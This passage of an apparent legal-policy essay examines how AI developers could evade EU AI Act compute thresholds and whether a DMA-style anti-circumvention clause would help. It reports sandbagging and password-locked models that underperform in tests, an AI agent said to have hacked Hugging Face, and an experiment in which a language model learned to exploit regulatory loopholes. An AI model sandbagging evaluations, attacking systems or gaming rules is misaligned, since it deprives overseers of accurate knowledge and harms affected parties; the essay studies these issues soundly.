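Now suppose the company picked the best one trillion of those tokens from ten trillion written by another model of the same size. Writing takes about two operations per parameter per token, so writing all ten trillion takes 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the company counted only the compute for the text it kept, its total would be 9.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Under the guidelines, it must normally count the compute for the discarded text too, which brings the total to 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and puts the model above the threshold.

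Under the guidelines, providers should generally count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, including compute used for fine-tuning and for training any models whose weights they merge into the new one. Every operation counts equally whatever its numerical precision, so switching to less precise arithmetic doesn't reduce the total.

The exceptions are easier to exploit. Providers are allowed to leave out the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data. The company in the example could get back under the threshold by publishing the text it generated, although its rivals could then use it too. Estimates also have a 30% margin of error, so a provider that honestly reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP may have passed 10²⁵.

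Distillation is probably the largest gap. A developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, and the small model can keep much of the larger one's ability. Yew and colleagues list this as a way to stay under the compute threshold, and the guidelines expressly exclude the compute that went into the larger model. Another passage in the guidelines treats whatever a provider develops from a large training run as the same model. The duties for the larger model may therefore also cover a distilled version, but the guidelines leave this unclear, and the passage doesn't apply to a company that distils somebody else's model.

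Under a separate threshold, a company that modifies another developer's model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, that means more than 2 × 10²⁵. The Commission concedes that few modifications currently reach this threshold, and a company could weaken a model's safeguards with far less compute. However, the Commission could still act against a small but dangerous change, because the threshold is only an indication of whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A developer also cannot exploit the threshold by having a contractor modify its model, because modifications made on the developer's behalf count as its own.

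The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. As with gatekeepers, it doesn't have to show that the company was trying to avoid the rules. The duties then begin when the provider learns of the decision. In law, the provider of a model with high-impact capabilities has those duties from the start, whatever the model's compute, but it has to notify the Commission only if the model passes a compute threshold. The Commission must find other high-impact models itself. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

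Companies may also influence what evaluators find. Yew and colleagues describe developers choosing benchmarks on which a model does poorly, or training it to underperform in tests, a practice called sandbagging. Researchers have trained models whose test scores depend on whether the user enters a password. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to run its own evaluations. This helps against selective reporting, but not necessarily against a model trained to underperform.

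### What is a serious incident?

The duty to report serious incidents depends heavily on how "serious incident" is defined. For AI systems, the AI Act counts an incident as serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The guidelines apply the same list to models with systemic risk and add serious cybersecurity breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure", including theft of the model's parameters and cyberattacks.

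That wording fits an attack on the developer better than an attack by the model. In July 2026, days before the Commission's enforcement powers began, an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, as Stan reported. If "cyberattacks" includes those a model carries out, a provider would have to report such an attack. If it doesn't, the provider would have to report the attack only if it led to one of the listed harms, and a provider that stopped the attack early could argue that it caused none of them. If the model was still in internal testing, the provider could also dispute that the model was on the market.

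Providers have similar freedom in their safety work. Martino Lena (2026) points out in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that they decide for themselves what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. They don't have to disclose these as decisions, so an outsider may see a test result without seeing the choices behind it.

### Specific fixes in place of a general clause

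None of the AI Act's original 113 articles is a general anti-circumvention clause, and the 2026 amendment did not add one. The Act's recital 22 explains a rule about the Act's geographic scope and can't create a wider duty by itself. The amendment's recital 12 mentions circumvention, but the word there refers to people defeating an AI system's safeguards.

Yew and colleagues don't propose a general clause either. They suggest the legislature clarify that the AI Act covers AI combined with human review or ordinary software. They want technical standards to specify details such as what an open-source release must contain and how to count compute when training is split across many separate devices. They also want independent assessors to carry out risk assessments, because companies now largely assess themselves.

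The guidelines do some of this, but standards have come slowly. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists one published standard, on quality management. The European standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models. It refers providers of these models to a code of practice, but following the code doesn't give them the legal presumption of compliance that following a standard would.

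American state laws use similar thresholds, and their definitions include some protection against gaming. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the count includes operations used for later fine-tuning and other material modifications. Its heavier duties apply to developers whose annual revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, is above $500 million. A large company therefore can't escape those duties by moving its AI work into a small subsidiary. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. Later amendments brought the law closer to California's.

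California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, contained something closer to an anti-avoidance rule. It applied to affiliated companies that purposely and unreasonably arranged their corporate structure to limit or avoid liability. If the arrangement would have frustrated the recovery of penalties or damages, courts would have had to disregard it and hold the companies jointly liable. Like Article 13(1) of the Digital Markets Act, the rule depended on purpose and covered one kind of arrangement. It would not have covered a developer that kept its model just below the compute threshold.

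## Would a clause like Article 13 work in AI law?

No legislator, scholar or campaign group appears to have named Article 13 as a template for AI rules, so anyone who wants to copy it has to make the case from scratch. The DMA High-Level Group (2026), a body of EU digital regulators, has asked for clarity on how far the Digital Markets Act already covers AI services, which is a separate question.

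### The clause, part by part

| Article 13 | A version for AI | What the AI Act already has |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraph 1: no splitting of services to escape the thresholds | No splitting of models, training runs or companies | Guidelines that add up the compute behind one model |
| Paragraph 4: no behaviour that undermines a duty | The same, for duties to test models, reduce risks, report incidents and keep models secure | Broadly worded duties |
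| Paragraph 6: no degraded service or slanted design | No obstruction of evaluators, customers or users | A ban on harmful manipulation by AI systems |
| Paragraph 7: the regulator can specify measures | The same | A similar power in Article 93 |

Much of the gaming in AI law is aimed at avoiding the duties altogether, and a copy of Article 13(4) would not stop it. That paragraph binds gatekeepers the Commission has already designated and protects duties they already have. A developer whose model stays under the compute threshold has no systemic-risk duties to undermine. Only Article 13(1) covers companies outside the regime, and it prohibits a single technique, used for a single purpose. To cover more, drafters would have to extend it to any arrangement made mainly to stay below a threshold, which would resemble a tax rule more than Article 13(4).

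American states have already addressed companies splitting up to stay under a threshold. New York's RAISE Act originally covered developers that spent more than $5 million on computing for one frontier model and more than $100 million in total. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amended law instead uses California's revenue test, which includes affiliates' revenue. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amended law also counts the compute used for later modifications along with that used for the original training run.

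A general ban on undermining safety duties would probably add less than it seems to. If a provider tested and released a model, then a month later gave it the ability to run code without testing it again, the specific duty would already cover this. In its guidelines, the European Commission expects providers to assess systemic risk throughout a model's life. In the Apple and Meta cases, too, the specific duties were worded broadly enough to make the general clause unnecessary. The ban would be more useful for incident reporting. A company could report every serious incident it knew about and still report very few because it punished staff for raising problems.

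Paragraph 6 does not fit AI law well. The Digital Markets Act gives users choices that a gatekeeper can obstruct with a confusing screen, whereas a model provider owes most of its duties to the Commission and to companies that build on its model. The AI Act does ban AI systems that manipulate people in ways likely to cause significant harm, but that ban doesn't cover how a system's maker complies with the law. Evaluators' access to models is a better parallel, because a provider could make the Commission's own evaluations "unduly difficult" by offering a slow connection or a version without the tools that paying customers get.

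The AI Act would need to copy little of the power to specify measures, because Article 93 already lets the Commission request that a model provider take steps to comply, reduce a serious systemic risk or withdraw the model. The Commission can also fine a provider that refuses. Experience under the Digital Markets Act suggests that the harder task is writing the measures. In January 2026 the Commission opened two specification proceedings against Google, one on access to Android for rival AI services and one on sharing search data. In *The DMA Compliance Trap*, Năsulea and Năsulea (2026) object that deep access for outside services conflicts with EU cybersecurity law, and that sharing search data conflicts with privacy law. They wrote for EPICENTER, a network of free-market think tanks that is generally sceptical of such regulation, but the conflict they describe could easily arise in AI safety.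 For example, an order to give outside evaluators full access to a model's parameters would create more opportunities to steal them.

### Two training runs, each below the threshold

Suppose a developer trains a model in two runs, one of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and one of 5 × 10²⁴. Each is below the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵, but together they total 1.1 × 10²⁵.

No general clause is necessary if the second run continues training the model from the first, or if the developer merges the results of the two. The European Commission's guidelines already add the compute together in these cases, however long the pause between runs. A developer that plans both runs from the start has to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the total will pass the threshold, which may be before the first run begins. If it decides on the second run later, the two weeks start when it can foresee the higher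 total.

The 30% margin of error would allow an estimate of 8.5 × 10²⁴ here, but only if that figure reflects the provider's best judgement and the provider documents its assumptions. A provider that knew the true total and chose the low figure would not meet the first condition.

The answer changes if the runs produce two models that never share parameters. Each model then has its own total, which is below the threshold. The developer could still sell them as one product in which the models improve each other's answers. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, an analysis by the law firm Fenwick, describes an experiment in which researchers combined six openly available models. The combination beat the much more prominent GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how well models follow instructions. Fenwick considers it unclear how current thresholds would treat such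 a combination.

A ban modelled on Article 13(1) would apply to the two models if the developer had separated them to escape the threshold. Such a ban would matter less for AI than it does for platforms, though. A messaging service that splits into two apps keeps all its users, and so most of its power over the market. A developer that splits its training budget generally gets less capable models, because each is trained with less compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) considers compute fairly hard to circumvent for this reason. If two small models together do match a large one, the regulator can find that out by testing the product, without needing to know why the developer built it that way.

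### The same capability with less compute

Suppose another developer uses only 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but its researchers have found a better training method, so the model performs as well as one trained with 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

This seems to be circumvention under Franck and Peitz's equivalence test, which compares a practice's effects with those the duty was meant to prevent. The model is as capable as one above the threshold, so it is presumably as dangerous, and its developer avoids the duties. But on that reasoning every advance in efficiency is circumvention, including those that developers would have made without the threshold. A test of purpose would catch too little, because better methods save money and a developer will nearly always have an innocent reason for using them.

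Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, do describe methods that save compute as potential loopholes, and they estimate the savings:

- Reusing an existing model, for instance by distillation, can cut the compute for training a new one by up to about ten times.
- Expanding a small trained model into a larger one saves between 20% and 76%.
- Using 100 to 1,000 times more compute when the model answers questions usually makes up for about 100 times less in training.

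Pistillo and Villalobos want regulators to take all of these into account when they apply a threshold. If the last estimate is right, a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP could perform like one trained with 10²⁷, which is roughly what leading models use. They concede that their figures come from experiments that were not designed to measure such savings. The compute a model uses to generate answers is also hard to build into a threshold, because customers can buy more of it after the model's release.

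The AI Act appears to treat a better training method as innovation rather than circumvention. Article 51 lets the Commission change the compute threshold and add other measures of capability as algorithms improve, so the legislature expected developers to become more efficient and chose to respond by updating the law. Under the Commission's more explicit guidelines, providers need not count compute used for research that only teaches their staff how to train models more efficiently.

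The developer could still face the heavier duties, which apply to any model as capable as the most advanced ones, whatever its compute. The model in this example probably isn't that capable, because one that performs like a model trained with 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP is likely to be well behind the leaders in late 2026. Even the provider of the larger model could ask the Commission to lift its classification because the model is well behind the leaders. It could not argue instead that its safeguards remove the systemic risk, because the guidelines rule out that argument.

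The real gap is that the duty to notify the Commission still depends on compute. Requiring notification when a model matches the most advanced models on tests would close that gap without any accusation of evasion, but it would depend on honest testing.

California considered something close to an equivalence test. A May 2024 draft of SB 1047 covered models trained with enough compute that they could be expected to perform at least as well as a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations in 2024. Developers would have used common benchmarks to judge this. Legislators later replaced the test with fixed thresholds for compute and spending, as Pistillo and Villalobos note. New York also simplified its rule when amendments removed the provision on distilled models. Both changes made the law easier to apply, but they also made it easier for developers to plan ways to avoid it.

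### Four objections and their replies

The AI Act lets the Commission fine a model provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so companies need to know what the Act forbids. The Digital Markets Act's general anti-circumvention clause supplements fairly precise rules. Many AI safety duties, however, are already open-ended standards, such as the duty to ensure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity, and a ban on undermining them would be even vaguer.

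An anti-circumvention clause could subject a company to the duties it tried to avoid without punishing it for the attempt. EU courts already make this distinction under an unwritten principle against abuse of law. In *Halifax*, a 2006 VAT case, the Court of Justice held that authorities may undo the advantage gained from an abusive arrangement, but need a clear legal basis to punish it. An AI regulator could likewise apply the duties to the model first and fine the company only if it then disobeyed. This largely answers the objection based on the principle of legality, but a company would risk little by trying a workaround once.

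Safety effects are harder to compare than market effects, which is a serious problem for the equivalence test. An enforcer can observe hotel prices, commissions and lost bookings, but nobody can observe how much a weak evaluation raises the chance of a disaster that hasn't happened.

The comparison becomes easier if the enforcer looks at the immediate purpose of a duty. Testing is supposed to reveal what a model can do, and incident reports are supposed to show the Commission what went wrong. An enforcer can ask whether a practice left it knowing less than it would have if the provider had complied honestly, without estimating the probability of a catastrophe. This works for duties to test and report, but it helps much less with the duty to reduce risks, where the size of the risk is in dispute.

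**Regulators lack expertise and speed.** The compute threshold is a discouraging example. The Commission accepts in its *General FAQ* that it must adjust the threshold when technology requires, but it has still not updated it. Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025) reported in July 2025 that the Commission planned to brief member states on an update that September. By February 2026, a review of the threshold was one of the Commission's priorities for the year, but work on the criteria for systemic risk was not, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

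A general clause would let the Commission act against a new workaround without amending any rules. But the Commission's small evaluation unit would have to make a technical judgement in each case. The clause would therefore shift work from rule drafters to investigators, who are scarce in AI.

**AI rules cover far more companies than the Digital Markets Act does.** Glade Michel Wirtz says the Act is relatively easy to apply partly because the Commission formally names each gatekeeper. The Commission can discuss a doubtful practice with seven companies before it becomes a dispute. It can't do that with every business that builds or uses a high-risk AI system, and many of those businesses could not afford the legal advice that a vague ban would require.

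Lawmakers could limit the clause to providers of models with systemic risk. Pistillo and Villalobos counted around 20 models above 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2024. The number has been rising, but one company often makes several of these models. The limit would address the objection about the number of companies covered, but it would make the clause useless against a developer that avoids the category altogether.

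### Bright lines or broad standards

The best argument for a numerical line is that a regulator has to decide which models to examine before it has examined them. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* compares compute with alternatives such as the number of users or the money spent on a model. These are even less closely related to a model's performance, and many can be measured only after release, when it may be too late. Compute is also easy to calculate, as Heim and Koessler note. A small developer can establish in an afternoon that it is far below 10²⁵ FLOP, but it might need a lawyer to establish that it complies with a ban on "undermining" the law.

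The argument against relying on such lines is that a good proxy can become a bad one. The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, uses the term "governance misspecification" for a legal rule that relies unsuccessfully on a proxy. It borrowed the idea from AI safety research, where a system trained to maximise a measurable score may achieve a high score without doing what its designers wanted.

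Courts can reduce the damage by interpreting ambiguous rules according to their purpose. This might help with terms such as "AI system" or "serious incident", but not with numerical thresholds, since no court could plausibly read a threshold of 10²⁵ to include 9 × 10²⁴.

The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends using a compute threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, with a mechanism for updating it. It seems most sensible to use the threshold to determine who must come forward, and then a standard to govern how they must behave. The AI Act already has this structure for general-purpose models, which is another reason to expect only a modest benefit from a general anti-circumvention clause.

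### An experiment in closing loopholes

AI may make it much easier to search for loopholes. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) built SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated rule systems. They created 32 of these by taking real regulations and removing amendments that had closed known loopholes. Another 20 contained planted loopholes, and the remaining 20 moved those loopholes into fictional worlds.

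The researchers then trained a language model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for plans that scored well under each set of rules. Nobody told it to look for loopholes. When a plan exploited a loophole, the software wrote a patch and added it to the rules. Later plans that violated a patch received no reward.

On the 32 historical systems, the model rediscovered 61.25% of the known loopholes, and 90.85% of the strategies it found matched a known one. The same model without this training found 53.75% with the same number of attempts, so training helped, but the model already had most of the ability. On the fictional systems, the untrained model did better, with 60.6% against 52.1%.

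When Liu and colleagues extended training from 10 rounds to 100 on five historical systems, the model kept finding loopholes despite the patches, between 12 and 65 in each system. Many patches addressed the wording of a strategy but not its mechanism, so later plans kept the mechanism and adapted to the new wording. The patches still had some effect, since scores usually peaked early and no plans passed in four of the five systems by the last round. In a separate experiment, making penalties 20 times larger delayed the first discovery but hardly changed how many loopholes the model eventually found.

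All this supports Franck and Peitz's worry that specific fixes invite new workarounds. But Liu and colleagues did not test a general clause, so their results do not show that one would do better. Each of their patches closed one loophole after the model had found it. A general clause also needs somebody to recognise that a plan defeats a rule's purpose, and when the researchers asked the model to review its own loopholes, it flagged only 37% as exploitative. The experiment did not involve human regulators, who might do better or worse.

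The study has other limits. A second language model simulated the consequences of each plan and judged whether the plan matched a known loophole, although its judgements agreed with human ones in 93 of 100 sampled cases. Real institutions are more complicated than the simulations, and the researchers tested none of the leading closed models. The historical loopholes were public knowledge, so the model may have read about some of them in its original training data. Liu and colleagues suggest that regulators could use the method to test draft rules and have human experts check the results. That may be the more useful lesson for AI law, since a legislature can fix a definition more easily before companies build products around it.

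### Regulating developers instead of models

A proposal from the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, would apply rules for the most advanced AI to the companies that develop it instead of to individual models. Neither of the two compute cases would matter under such a law, because a large developer would have the same duties whether it trained one model or two, and however efficient its methods were. It also couldn't avoid those duties by keeping its best model for internal use.

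A general anti-circumvention clause would fit a law that applied to particular companies, as the DMA applies to gatekeepers, better than it fits the AI Act. The regulator would know which companies were covered and could discuss doubtful practices with them in advance. The California and New York laws partly take this approach by reserving their heavier duties for large developers, but they still cover only developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations.

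Companies can get around company-based thresholds in different ways. Counting affiliates stops a company from simply splitting itself up to stay below the threshold, but it could still fund a formally independent laboratory and license its models. Revenue is also a weak proxy for danger. A new laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and nothing yet to sell would fall below a $500 million revenue threshold, while a profitable company with cautious plans might exceed it. A threshold based on spending on AI development would cover the new laboratory, but it would lead to disputes about which spending counts. It would still miss a small team that found a much cheaper way to train a dangerous model, so a regulator would need the power to designate developers based on what their models can do.
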